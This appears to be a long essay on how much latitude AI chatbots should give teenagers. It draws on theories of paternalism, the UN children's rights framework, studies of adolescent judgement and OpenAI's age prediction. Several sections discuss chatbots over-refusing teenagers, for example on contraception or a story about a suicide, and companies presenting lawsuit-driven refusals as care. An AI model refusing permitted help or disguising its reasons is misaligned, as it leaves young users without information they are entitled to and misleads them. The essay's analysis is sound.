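In a 1980 essay, Feinberg focused on the adult a child will become rather than on her present choices. A child cannot yet use some of the rights that adults have, but other people can violate them in advance. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, yet anyone who cut off his legs would violate his later right to do so. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" and referred to them collectively as the child's right to an open future. According to Bandman's *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), the trustee protects the child partly from her parents and partly from herself.

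Feinberg thought that respect for a mature adult's autonomy forbids others to stop her from doing what she wants now, even if it will narrow her options later. A 16-year-old may throw away an option that she would want at 25, which seems to be a reason to restrict her for her own sake, even if she knows what she is doing. But if she is as competent as the adult, others should not stop her either, unless the two differ in some relevant way other than competence, and Feinberg's right to an open future does not establish such a difference.

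Millum raises more basic objections in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. The baby example persuades people partly because cutting off the baby's legs would wrong him today, whether or not he ever learned to walk. Also, a right that someone will have later doesn't show what others owe her now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he would refuse tomorrow.

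Millum also asks how open the future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote of sending a child into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, which Millum finds implausible. A right to a reasonable range of options is easier to accept, but it doesn't determine which options matter. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that the sound claims people base on such a right can instead rest on children's interests or on other, undisputed rights.

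Those interests certainly include avoiding losses she could never undo. That is a strong reason for caution about a diet that could permanently damage a 14-year-old's health. In the contraception case, it is a reason to answer, because an unwanted pregnancy would limit a 15-year-old's future far more than a conversation about a pill would.

### Choices that are not yet one's own

Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, asks what could justify treating someone "as if her choices are not quite her own to make". She answers, as the philosophy education group PLATO summarises it in *What is a child*, that children are in a predicament because they do not yet have a settled point of view from which to govern themselves. They work towards one partly by trying on different selves in play, and adults owe them help in reaching it.

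In her later article, Schapiro distinguishes the complaint that children choose badly from the complaint that their choices are not yet fully their own. She thinks only the second can justify adult authority to someone like Cohen, who believes that people have a right to choose badly. She compares a child, who is not yet herself, to a severely depressed friend who is temporarily not herself and decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. You might be entitled to trick the friend into your car and drive her somewhere that lifts her mood, because the depression has taken over her judgement.

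On this view, adults who restrict a child do not override her will, but they must earn their authority by serving her interests better than her impulses would, helping her become able to govern herself, and, as far as possible, giving her principled reasons, even if she cannot fully grasp them yet. An apology and a helpline number would not count as such reasons, though a short explanation of the rule might.

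The theory fits small children best. Schapiro's main examples are a two-year-old choosing pyjamas and a six-year-old who has drawn on her father's desk. Franklin-Hall points out that many adults lack firm commitments or have never questioned the values they grew up with. If a 16-year-old's choices are not her own for those reasons, neither are the choices of many 40-year-olds. He also wonders how a desire can be alien to a child who has no settled self.

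In 1999 Schapiro suggested that children acquire authority over their lives one area at a time, which is close to the idea behind Gillick. By 2003 she thought instead that adults start with authority over children as a class and then decide which freedoms to grant by asking how well a child will use them. Both views allow more latitude at 17 than at 13, but the older teenager could claim it as her own only under the first. Under the second, adults would have to decide that it was good for her.

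### Childhood as a stage of life

Laura Dekker, from the Netherlands, was 13 in 2009 when she set about becoming the youngest person to sail around the world alone. She succeeded in January 2012. In *Sailing alone* (2012), Anderson and Claassen ask whether society should stop a precocious teenager from taking a risk that it would let an adult take. If she sails as well as an adult, treating like cases alike suggests that society should not stop her, but that seems to ignore childhood as a distinct stage of life.

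Anderson and Claassen call childhood a regime, a set of arrangements that belong together. It includes limited liability for children, parents' duty to supervise them and fixed age thresholds, and its purpose is to give children a setting in which to develop autonomy. They conclude that individual children should not be able to qualify early for adulthood by meeting criteria that ignore age.

The risks of letting teenagers qualify early for legal adulthood don't rule out giving them more latitude one subject at a time. A girl who became a legal adult at 15 might no longer have a curfew, but she might also lose her claim to support, and ambitious parents might push other children to qualify. A chatbot that answers a 15-year-old's question about contraception does not make her an adult, and neither does a doctor who finds her Gillick competent. She still has to go to school, and her parents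 still have to feed her.

Franklin-Hall attacks the first premise. He accepts that many adolescents are as competent as many adults, but thinks adults may still hold them to a higher standard because they are at the beginning of their lives. He thinks the most important kind of autonomy is authority over the shape of one's whole life, including work, family and values. If the state put an adult back under a guardian, the adult would lose control of a life already under way, but a 16-year-old has not built one yet. If everybody knows that she will take charge in a few years, making her wait does not deny that the life is hers. He defends the mother who is stricter with her 16-year-old than with her 22-year-old, while admitting that the younger one is more mature.

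This answers Archard's comparison with height. Short people stay short, but every adult was once 16, so an age rule can treat people equally over their whole lives. This argument does not work for someone who will die before adulthood, and Franklin-Hall accepts that a competent teenager with a very short life expectancy should have an adult's freedom sooner.

He also says that a restriction must be likely to benefit the teenager and must not force her to violate her deepest moral or religious convictions. When a choice cannot wait, adults must still leave her an adequate range of options in later life. He thinks this rules out making a teenager carry a pregnancy to term, but allows adults to stop her from leaving school to become an athlete. So even a philosopher who thinks age matters in itself offers little support for refusing the 15-year-old.

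Many of the requests that teenagers bring to a chatbot also have little effect on the course of their lives. A boy who asks whether alcohol is dangerous with his medication needs an answer now, and gaining full authority over his life in three years won't help him. In *The New Law of the Child*, Dailey and Rosenbury object that American law reduces children's interests to dependency and attaining autonomy. They want it to promote a broader range of interests, including exposure to new ideas and expressions of identity, which matter to a teenager now.

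### Are age lines arbitrary?

People who call an age line arbitrary may mean that age is irrelevant, or only that the exact figure could have been different. The second claim is certainly true, but having some figure may be better than having none. Scott (2000), in *The Legal Construction of Adolescence*, reports that the age of majority used to be 21, apparently because medieval lawyers presumed that most men could carry armour by then. In the United States it fell to 18 after a constitutional amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote during the Vietnam War, when the government was drafting people too young to vote.

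Scott, a law professor, thinks fixed ages work well for most purposes. They tell everybody who deals with a young person where she stands, and they cost little to apply. Individual assessment is expensive and brings uncertainty and error, so the law tends to use it only when the stakes are high. Her main example is the hearing at which a pregnant teenager can try to show that she is mature enough to decide on an abortion without involving her parents. A fixed age is also hard to abuse, since an official who dislikes a girl's choice can call her immature but cannot call her 14 when she is 17. (Online, of course, she can call herself 18.)

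Fixed ages can also produce gradual change. Americans can legally drive several years before they can legally drink. Many states also phase in driving, with a learner's permit, then a restricted licence that often carries a night-time curfew, and then a full licence. None of these rules requires anyone to judge a teenager's general maturity.

Franklin-Hall is not satisfied with age as a stand-in for competence. He argues that liberals would not let a government restrict basic freedoms by race or sex because of a weak correlation with some ability. He also argues that strict parents cannot defend relying on age as a way to avoid individual assessment, because they can adapt their rules to their own child. The comparison with race is unfair, because everyone outgrows being 16, but he is right about parents. A company's position is between that of parents and a legislature, because it knows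 less about a teenager than her parents do and possibly more than a legislature does.

Scott's defence depends on waiting being harmless, and she notes that most adolescents have no pressing need to sign contracts. For young offenders, whom crude categories have harmed, she wants the law to treat adolescence as a separate category. A 15-year-old who needs emergency contraception also cannot wait until she is 18. But a company could set a lower age for that subject instead of assessing her, as many American legislatures have done for consent to treatment.

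### Evolving capacities

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, supports something like graded autonomy. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in exercising her rights, in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". The child has the rights from the start, and her parents should guide her less as she becomes able to use them herself.

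Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her, and requires adults to weigh those views according to her age and maturity. Under Article 17, governments must ensure that children have access to information from a variety of sources, especially information that promotes their well-being and health, and should encourage guidelines to protect them from harmful material.

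General Comment 20, issued in 2016 by the committee that monitors the Convention, explains how this applies to adolescents. It recommends minimum ages for decisions such as consenting to health care, but says that a younger child who shows sufficient understanding should also be able to consent or refuse. Like Tennessee's Rule of Sevens, this makes age a starting point and lets a younger person prove they are competent. The comment also asks governments to consider presuming that adolescents are competent to seek preventive or urgent sexual health services. Under that presumption, the 15-year-old would not have to prove competence.

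In General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the committee recognises that children's competence develops unevenly across activities and that the risks they face online change with age. It wants filters to keep harmful material from children without cutting them off from information, and it says that children should not need a parent's consent to use online counselling services.

These documents count most clearly against a single band for ages 13 to 17, because capacities evolve a great deal over those years. They do not specify the ages at which the rules should change. They also do not always favour more latitude, since the committee insists that adolescents keep their right to protection as they take on responsibility, and a company could cite the same principle for stricter rules at 13. The Convention binds governments, which are supposed to regulate companies, and the general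 comments are guidance on interpreting it.

### Who may restrict a teenager?

A person needs both a paternalistic reason and some standing to act on it. A neighbour may be right that the 16-year-old next door goes to bed too late, but he has no standing to send her to bed.

Even parents need a justification for their authority over a child. Noggle remarks in *Special Agents* that the parent-child relationship would count as oppression if one adult imposed it on another. But parents have good claims to this authority because they are responsible for the child, usually love her, and can quickly drop a rule that works badly. Scott suggests that parental rights are in some sense compensation for the burdens the law places on parents.

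The state has a stake in how children turn out and a duty to protect those whose parents fail them. It can also overrule parents, as when it requires children to go to school. Its officials know far less about any particular child than her parents do, but they have to answer to courts and voters.

An AI company has none of these claims. It did not raise the child, nobody elected it, and it may have its own reasons to keep her talking or to avoid a lawsuit. However, it needs less authority if it only declines to help, just as a bookseller who would rather not sell a 14-year-old a book about fasting does not need anyone's permission to refuse. Feinberg was mainly concerned with what the law may force people to do. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson finds that Feinberg does not commit himself on whether private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons in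 their dealings with one another.

A company that does more than refuse to answer needs a stronger justification. If its chatbot pretends not to know an answer, it deceives the teenager, and if it alerts her parents, it exposes something she meant to keep private. Schapiro thinks adults may keep some frightening truths from children, but only because they have an authority that a software company does not obviously have. An imminent danger to life could justify alerting her parents without that authority, much as it would justify a stranger calling an ambulance.

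A company is often justified in being more cautious with a teenager than a parent would be, because it usually knows less about her. A father who gives his 17-year-old daughter a frank answer about drugs knows whether she has been unhappy lately and can see how she is afterwards. The company usually has neither advantage and has to write rules for strangers. If her father tells the company that she may have frank answers, it loses much of this justification, because someone who knows her has made the judgement. It could still refuse to write something it thought wrong for anyone.

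Deference to parents can also make a company too cautious. If it refused to answer the 15-year-old because her mother might object, it would give the mother a veto over information, even though under Gillick she may have no veto over the treatment.

The bookseller's freedom to refuse is harmless partly because there are other bookshops. If a few companies supply most of the assistants that teenagers use, and all adopt similar rules, those rules begin to work like a law that no legislature has passed. Each of those companies should at least publish its rules and reasons, as Reinecke and colleagues ask of the British government.

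A company should also be honest about why it refuses a teenager's request. Godwin argues that an intervention that harms a person more than it helps her cannot be justified as paternalism. So a company that refuses for a teenager's own good has to weigh the harm of refusing against the benefit to her. Refusing mainly to avoid lawsuits may be sensible, but it is not paternalism, and the company should not present it as care.

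### The 17-year-old's short story

Under Altman's policy, an adult would get help with this story and a 17-year-old would not. To justify refusing, a soft paternalist would need some sign that the teenager did not understand what she was doing or could not control it, and writing a sad story does not show either. The worry is that the story may be about her. The bystander at the bridge is a good model here. He would stop her briefly, ask how she is, and help if her answer was reassuring. But an 18-year-old can be just as desperate, so the same check makes sense for both. The equal-competence argument also supports using the same check, unless the company would rather refuse adults as well.

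Concern about irreversible harm is a reason to omit a workable method from the story, whoever is writing it, but not to omit the character's last conversation with her brother. The committee's distinction between harmful material and information supports the same conclusion.

Schapiro's theory defends adult authority, but it supports the writer more than one might expect. A short story lets a 17-year-old speak in voices other than her own, much as play does for a younger child. Franklin-Hall, too, values adolescence partly because it gives people time to imagine different identities and futures.

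A company could still use Franklin-Hall to defend a stricter rule at 17, and Scott to defend a line at 18. But Franklin-Hall requires the rule to be likely to benefit her, and Scott's defence requires the wait to be harmless. A refusal has no obvious benefit for a writer who is well. If she is not well, it may end the conversation in which she was closest to saying so. Waiting until her birthday may not be harmless, since her coursework could be due next week, or she could be writing because a friend has died.

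The company might reply that it cannot tell which writers are in danger, and that a blanket rule protects the few who are. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how many of those few a refusal would protect, and on whether the AI could protect them just as well by leaving out the method and asking how they are.

The case for a stricter rule is stronger for a 13-year-old. Adults can reasonably guide her for five more years, and under Article 5 her parents still have a larger role. A company could ask her more questions first, or help with the characters without depicting the death. If she wanted to go further, a parent or teacher who had read the draft would be much better placed than the company to let her.

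## What studies show about adolescent judgement

A company that writes rules for millions of teenagers needs to know how many of them can decide as well as an adult, and in what circumstances. Psychologists have studied this for more than forty years, at first mostly by asking young people about medical treatment. How well teenagers decide seems to depend a great deal on how calm they are at the time.

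### Medical decisions

In the best-known study, *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Weithorn and Campbell gave a small sample of 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical choices about treatment for conditions such as diabetes and epilepsy. They scored the answers against four legal standards of competence. According to the summary in *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001), the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but the treatments they preferred were just as reasonable. A reasonable choice is therefore weak evidence of competence, since a child can evidently make one without understanding much.

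The study had only about 24 people at each age, so it could reliably detect only large differences. It shows that the 14-year-olds were not far behind the adults, but not that they were equal. The illnesses were also hypothetical. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) still called the research on children's legal capacities "fragile". The psychiatrists Hawkins and Curtice, in *Consent in minors*, are more confident and describe the literature as "of one voice" about adolescents' ability to pass tests of legal competence.

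Some of the later studies are not very informative. Billick and colleagues asked 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18 a set of 19 questions, such as what their medicine would do and what might happen without it. All but two passed, so the test cannot show which of them were competent. The pass mark came from a questionnaire for adult psychiatric patients, and they accept that children may need a different one.

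*Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) offers better evidence on age. It reported on 161 patients in the Netherlands, aged 6 to 18, who were eligible to join real medical studies. Experts judged each child's competence from a structured interview. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years, but it would have excluded about one in five of the competent children and admitted about one in six of the children who were not competent.

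A second paper on the same patients, *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015), looks at what else predicted the experts' judgements. Age explained about 56 per cent of the variation and intelligence another 13 per cent, while experience of illness made almost no difference. Parents considered 79 per cent of the children competent, while the experts considered 62 per cent competent. The riskiness of the research had no detectable effect, but only 16 children were eligible for a study in the highest risk category. The paper therefore offers little evidence on whether children understand less when more is at stake, a question that matters to anyone applying a sliding scale.

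A pilot study on genetic testing, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, produced similar cut-offs of 10.0 and 11.8 years. Nearly every chatbot user aged 13 or over would count as competent if these figures applied to them, but the Dutch patients were making one particular kind of decision, with an adult there to explain it. Most were also too young to show much about differences between the ages of 13 and 17. The average age of those found incompetent was 8.9, so the sample can't have included many incompetent teenagers.

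Young teenagers do less well with legal decisions. Grisso and colleagues (2003) tested 927 adolescents and 466 young adults, some of them in detention, on the abilities a defendant needs to stand trial. Those aged 15 and under did worse than the young adults, and more of them were as impaired as people whom courts have found incompetent. Adolescents were also more likely to make choices that complied with authority, for instance about plea agreements. This supports the courts' view that competence depends on the decision. If teenagers regard a fluent, confident answer as authoritative, they may also be more likely to comply with a chatbot.

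### Cold and hot cognition

*Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) includes the story of Elsa, a girl with diabetes. At 10 she understood her insulin pump well enough to adjust it herself, with only general supervision from her parents. At 12 she changed schools, stopped injecting insulin at lunch and hid her illness from her new friends. Whenever she saw her paediatrician, she was friendly and apologetic and promised to do better. She ended up in intensive care at 14, and again at 16 after drinking a lot of alcohol.

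Elsa would probably have passed a competence test at any of those appointments. In the clinic she used what psychologists call cold cognition, which is calm, unhurried reasoning. At school she needed hot cognition, which is reasoning under emotion, time pressure or the influence of peers. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues conclude that children can have the abilities needed for a medical decision by about 12, but that adolescence then makes them less competent in some situations. They attribute this to the brain's reward system developing earlier than the system that controls impulses.

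In 2009 the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues reported on tests of 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Basic cognitive abilities reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses and resisting peers, was still increasing in the twenties. They used this difference to explain an apparent contradiction in what the American Psychological Association had told the US Supreme Court. In a 1990 abortion case, the association said that adolescents could make such decisions about as well as adults. In a 2005 case about executing people for crimes they committed before 18, it argued that adolescents were less mature, and Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out the inconsistency in his dissent. Steinberg and his colleagues replied that both claims could be true, because a girl considering an abortion usually has time and advice, while many crimes are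 impulsive and happen in groups.

Ten years later, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,227 people of the same ages in 11 countries (*Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, 2019).

| | Cognitive capacity | Psychosocial maturity |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests involved | Repeating digits backwards, other memory tasks, producing as many words as possible in a minute | Resisting peers, waiting for a larger reward, learning to avoid losing decks of cards, pausing before starting a puzzle |
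| When scores reached adult levels | About 16 | After 18 |
| Main exceptions | Jordan, where the pattern was different | Jordan and Kenya, with no clear age trend; Colombia, where scores fell after the mid-twenties |

Icenogle and colleagues argue from these results for two legal ages. The first, perhaps 16, would cover decisions that people can usually make without pressure or strong emotion. The second, at 18 or later, would cover decisions in which immaturity is likely to affect judgement. *Coming of Age* (2018), Icenogle's dissertation on the same data, is more cautious about other countries. In some of them, self-control matured no later than reasoning did. She finds it unclear how the results should affect policy outside the United States, which is a problem for a company that wants one set of rules worldwide.

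The study is also less direct evidence about hot cognition than it may seem. Researchers tested people one at a time, at home, at school or somewhere else they had chosen. The tasks measured traits that should matter when people are drunk, heartbroken or showing off to friends, but nobody was tested in those situations.

### Risk-taking with and without friends

A 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Steinberg came closer to a hot setting. About 300 people in three age groups played a driving game and had to decide how far to go after a traffic light turned yellow. They earned more by driving further, but lost out if they crashed. Some played alone and others with two people their own age. Having peers there roughly doubled the number of risks the 13-to-16-year-olds took, but made little difference to adults of 24 and over. Hawkins and Curtice cite later work that supports this pattern and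 links it to the value teenagers place on acceptance by their peers.

In 2015 Ivy Defoe and colleagues combined many laboratory studies of risk-taking. On average, adolescents took modestly more risks than adults (0.37 standard deviations). The gap was clearer in games that immediately showed players what they had won or lost. Younger adolescents took slightly more risks than older ones. But adolescents took no more risks than children, and they took fewer when one option was completely safe.

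Outside the laboratory, teenagers get into far more trouble than 9-year-olds. Defoe and colleagues suggest that this is partly because teenagers have more opportunity to take risks. A 9-year-old may be just as willing to take a risk, but does not have a car, a fake ID or an evening without supervision.

### Other explanations for risk-taking

Adolescents generally weigh risks, and when they act dangerously, they often know the dangers. Many people believe that teenagers take risks because they think nothing bad can happen to them, but Hawkins and Curtice report that studies find feelings of invulnerability no more often in adolescents than in adults.

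The psychologist Valerie Reyna thinks teenagers may weigh risks too literally. Her theory distinguishes the exact details of a risk from its gist, or basic meaning, and holds that adults rely more on gist. *Involving Minors in Decisions About Medical and Mental Health Care* (2021), a National Register course for psychologists, also presents this view. If someone offered a million dollars for one round of Russian roulette, most adults would refuse without calculating anything, because no amount of money is worth dying for. A teenager might compare a one-in-six chance of death with what a million dollars could buy.

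If Reyna is right, giving a teenager accurate figures could sometimes do harm. The average chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once is only a few per cent, and a 15-year-old who weighed that figure against an embarrassing trip to the pharmacy might decide not to go. It might help her more to hear that once can be enough and that she should not wait. On Reyna's theory, a competence test that rewards careful weighing of costs and benefits could also give high marks to the reasoning that gets some teenagers into danger.

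Other researchers put more weight on inexperience. New drivers crash most often in their first months on the road, and the rate then drops much faster than brain maturation could explain. Daniel Romer, Reyna and a colleague argued in 2017 that much adolescent risk-taking is a way of exploring and gaining experience. They think the persistent, impulsive risk-taking that does the most damage is concentrated in a minority of teenagers, whose weak self-control is often noticeable in early childhood.

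These explanations lead to different policies. If inexperience is the main cause, a teenager who asks about drugs needs good information, and refusing leaves her as inexperienced as before. If the cause is poor self-control around friends, information will not help her much when she has to choose, though a plan made in advance might. If the cause is opportunity, the main question is whether the answer would let her do something she otherwise could not. All three probably play a part, but the experiments cannot show how much each contributes to a particular kind of behaviour.

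### Averages and individuals

Group averages are useful for choosing an age limit, but they reveal little about the teenager who is asking. In the data from 11 countries, Icenogle and colleagues found that age explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity among participants aged 10 to 30. If maturity rises steadily with age and scores are equally spread out at every age, a randomly chosen 13-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen 17-year-old about 44 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a 26-year-old would outscore a 16-year-old only about 65 per cent of the time.

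This somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because short tests are noisy and differences between countries add to the spread. Better measurements within one country would probably separate the ages more clearly. But Defoe's result also shows considerable overlap. With a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, a randomly chosen adolescent would take more risks than a randomly chosen adult about 60 per cent of the time, not much more than the 50 per cent expected if the groups did not differ.

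Age predicts understanding better than it predicts self-control, at least among younger children. But Hein's figure of 56 per cent comes from patients aged 6 to 18. Age must explain much less among 13-to-17-year-olds, because most of the change in her patients happened before 12.

Development also differs from one teenager to the next, and different abilities do not develop together. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 young people who were between 11 and 18 during the study. A statistical model could estimate their ages to within about ten months from their self-control, risk-taking and reading of emotions, but the correlation of 0.71 left about half the variation in age unexplained. Boys who were far along in puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than other boys their age. In *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*,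 however, physically mature adolescents had better working memory and processed information faster than others their age. A 14-year-old boy who looks 17 may therefore think faster than his classmates but have less self-control.

### Is a conversation with a chatbot cold or hot?

A teenager who talks to a chatbot is often alone, without the other players who watched in Gardner and Steinberg's game. She can read an answer twice, ask what a word means, or think about it until the next day. In these respects a chatbot may be a colder setting than a doctor's office, where a nervous patient gets ten minutes.

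But she can also bring strong emotions with her. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21. According to Awesome Capital's *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026), 19.2 per cent had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, compared with 13.1 per cent in a similar survey a year earlier. NBC Palm Springs (2026) adds that this meant advice when they were feeling sad, angry, stressed or anxious. (Another estimate, in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), is that 12 per cent of adolescents use AI for mental health and emotional support. McBain's figure includes young adults, which may account for some of the gap.)

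A chatbot can be either kind of setting, depending on the conversation. A 16-year-old who asks in the afternoon how alcohol damages the liver, for a biology assignment, is in much the same position as Hein's patients. The studies of cold cognition suggest that she can handle the answer about as well as an adult. If she asks at one in the morning, after a breakup, how much she would have to drink to stop feeling anything, we can infer very little from those studies. She may understand alcohol as well as she did that afternoon but be much less able to act on what she knows.

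The time of day is only a rough clue, since many teenagers do homework at midnight or feel miserable at lunch. What she writes is probably a better clue.

A teenager who is calm when she asks a question may not be calm when she uses the answer. A boy might ask about mixing two drugs on a quiet Tuesday and take them at a party on Saturday, with his friends watching. Elsa, too, made good decisions at the clinic but bad ones at school. For requests like the boy's, a company has to consider the setting in which the teenager will act as well as the setting in which he asks.

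The 15-year-old who needs emergency contraception is probably frightened and short of time, so she is deciding in a hot setting. Fear may make it harder for her to weigh a complicated choice, but it does not justify withholding a pharmacy's address, and a clear answer might calm her down.

Calmness could be a misleading sign of good judgement in the 14-year-old dieter, who may have worked out her target weight over several quiet evenings. The distinction between cold and hot judgement explains lapses of self-control better than it explains a settled wish that is part of an illness.

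Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues think adolescents can often decide well if the people around them provide support. Awesome Capital reports that in McBain's survey, 63.3 per cent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not discussed this with anyone. For most of them, nobody who knew them could have noticed bad advice. Some might also have asked nobody at all without the chatbot.

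### Trust in chatbots

A teenager who reasons well can still make poor judgements if she misunderstands what she is talking to. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how a chatbot's manner affects young adolescents. They had 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents read two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there. In the other, it was kind but more factual, and mentioned that AI has no feelings. In both, it encouraged the student to speak to the group.

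Two-thirds of the children who expressed a view preferred the warm chatbot, and 14 per cent preferred the factual one. Among parents the figures were 53 and 29 per cent. On a five-point scale, the children gave the warm chatbot 3.6 for emotional closeness and the factual one 2.8. Their trust scores were closer, at 3.95 for the warm chatbot and 3.64 for the factual one. The children did not find either significantly more helpful. A company could therefore make its chatbot less intimate without making teenagers think its advice was worse.

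Kim and colleagues also report that the children who preferred the warm style had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the factual one. They describe the warm style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the scores support a milder conclusion. On a scale where the average young person scores 50, the children who preferred the warm style scored 51 for anxiety, which is about average, while those who preferred the factual style scored 45, which is below average. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression.

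Younger children trusted the warm chatbot more, but the correlation was weak, and nobody in the sample was older than 15. *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, from Neuroscience News, describes a national study from Florida Atlantic University that found 13-year-olds were among the teenagers most exposed to harm from chatbots. This is some reason to treat 13-year-olds differently from 17-year-olds. But exposure also depends on which products young teenagers use and for how long, so it is not a measure of judgement alone.

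Teenagers of the same age also differ in how much they trust AI. In *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of parents and their children, adolescents with higher emotional intelligence used AI less, trusted it less, and seemed less likely to share sensitive information with it. We can't tell whether emotional intelligence makes people more careful, because those teenagers may simply have more friends to talk to.

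Some teenagers see the danger of attachment to AI. In Hopelab's *Risks using AI for emotional support*, one girl imagines people who start using AI at 14 and by 21 "can't function like a normal person". But she was describing other people's future in a calm moment, and research on risk-taking shows that knowing about a risk does not always protect a teenager from it.

Adults misjudge chatbots too. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that users in general underestimate how much a chatbot tends to agree with them, and that it can sound confident whether or not it is right. If adults make this mistake as often as 16-year-olds do, that is a reason to improve chatbots for everyone rather than to make a special rule for teenagers.

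No study seems to have measured how well teenagers judge a chatbot's advice in their own conversations. The children in Kim's experiment read somebody else's conversation with the chatbot. All the advice they saw was sensible, so the experiment could not show whether a friendly manner would lead them to accept bad advice. The surveys record what teenagers use chatbots for, but not how well they judge the answers or what they do afterwards. The medical studies tested understanding with a human interviewer in the room. None of this research compares the same teenager's judgement in calm and distressed conversations, or tracks how it changes over months of talking to the same chatbot.

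An experiment could answer part of the question fairly easily. Researchers could have 13-year-olds, 17-year-olds and adults talk live with a chatbot that sometimes gave poor but harmless advice, such as a bad strategy for a game, and count how many in each group followed it. They could then repeat the test after a mildly stressful task, or with a friend in the room. Studying teenagers in real distress late at night would be much harder, because no ethics committee would let researchers give them bad advice to see whether they followed it.

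## Estimating age and assessing competence through a conversation

In those studies, the researchers knew their participants' ages and had prepared questions for them. A company whose chatbot talks to strangers usually has to infer a user's age from her habits, and it can learn about her competence only from what she tells the chatbot.

### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether each ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when the user is usually active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. An account that is busiest after 4 p.m. and deals mostly with school chemistry probably belongs to a teenager, although a private tutor might use ChatGPT similarly.

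OpenAI's age prediction can override the date of birth a user entered, and it can change. OpenAI may therefore move someone who has used the adult version for months to ChatGPT for Teens and email her an explanation of how to verify her age. If OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or has too little information, it applies the teen protections.

An adult appeals through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Once it confirms that she is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age.

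This appeal does little to correct the opposite mistake, where the system takes a 15-year-old for an adult. She has no obvious reason to appeal, and her parents cannot do it for her. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the verification.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified roughly 12 per cent of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be some 12 million teenagers. OpenAI may have improved the system since, though the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes test accounts that the system did not move to teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck with teen restrictions, but gives no rate. If OpenAI required less evidence before treating someone as a teenager,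 it would catch more teenagers but also wrongly restrict more adults.

### Why 14 and 16 are hard to tell apart

A graded policy would need to distinguish ages more finely than minor or adult. The best public figures on estimating age from photographs come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests commercial software. In 2024 it reported an average error of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for female faces.

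A made-up but realistic example shows the effect of an error of that size. Suppose a system's age estimates are right on average and normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of four years, which gives an average error of about 3.2 years. If it separates 14-year-olds from 30-year-olds with a cutoff at 22, it will misclassify about 2 per cent of each group. Separating 14-year-olds from 16-year-olds requires a cutoff at 15, and the system will then misclassify 40 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Software tuned to teenage faces can do better, but even halving the standard deviation leaves 31 per cent misclassified.

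A cautious company could raise the estimated age it requires. To let through only one 14-year-old in twenty, it would have to set the threshold at nearly 21, and only about 13 per cent of 16-year-olds would then pass.

Behaviour also distinguishes adults from teenagers better than it distinguishes teenagers of different ages. A 30-year-old usually has a job and may have children and questions about tax, but 14- and 16-year-olds both go to school and do homework in the evening. Some topics, such as a particular exam or a first driving lesson, help narrow down a teenager's age. However, a system that learns from users' stated ages will also learn from teenagers who added two years when they signed up.

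Confusing neighbouring ages does less damage, however, if latitude increases gradually with age. A 15-year-old mistaken for 16 would get slightly franker answers, while one mistaken for 30 would get everything an adult gets. So a policy with several steps would probably produce more errors than a single cutoff at 18, but most would be smaller.

### What each method costs in privacy

| Method | What the user gives up | How it tends to fail |
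|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Almost nothing | Nobody checks it |
| Prediction from behaviour | Continuing analysis of her topics, hours and habits | Needs an account with some history, and people's habits vary |
| Selfie | An image of her face, sent to another company | Cannot reliably separate people close in age |
| Identity document | Her name, date of birth and photograph | Many teenagers have no document, or a parent keeps it |
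| Age bracket from the device | Her bracket, passed to the apps she uses | Wrong if a parent enters the wrong date or the family shares a tablet |

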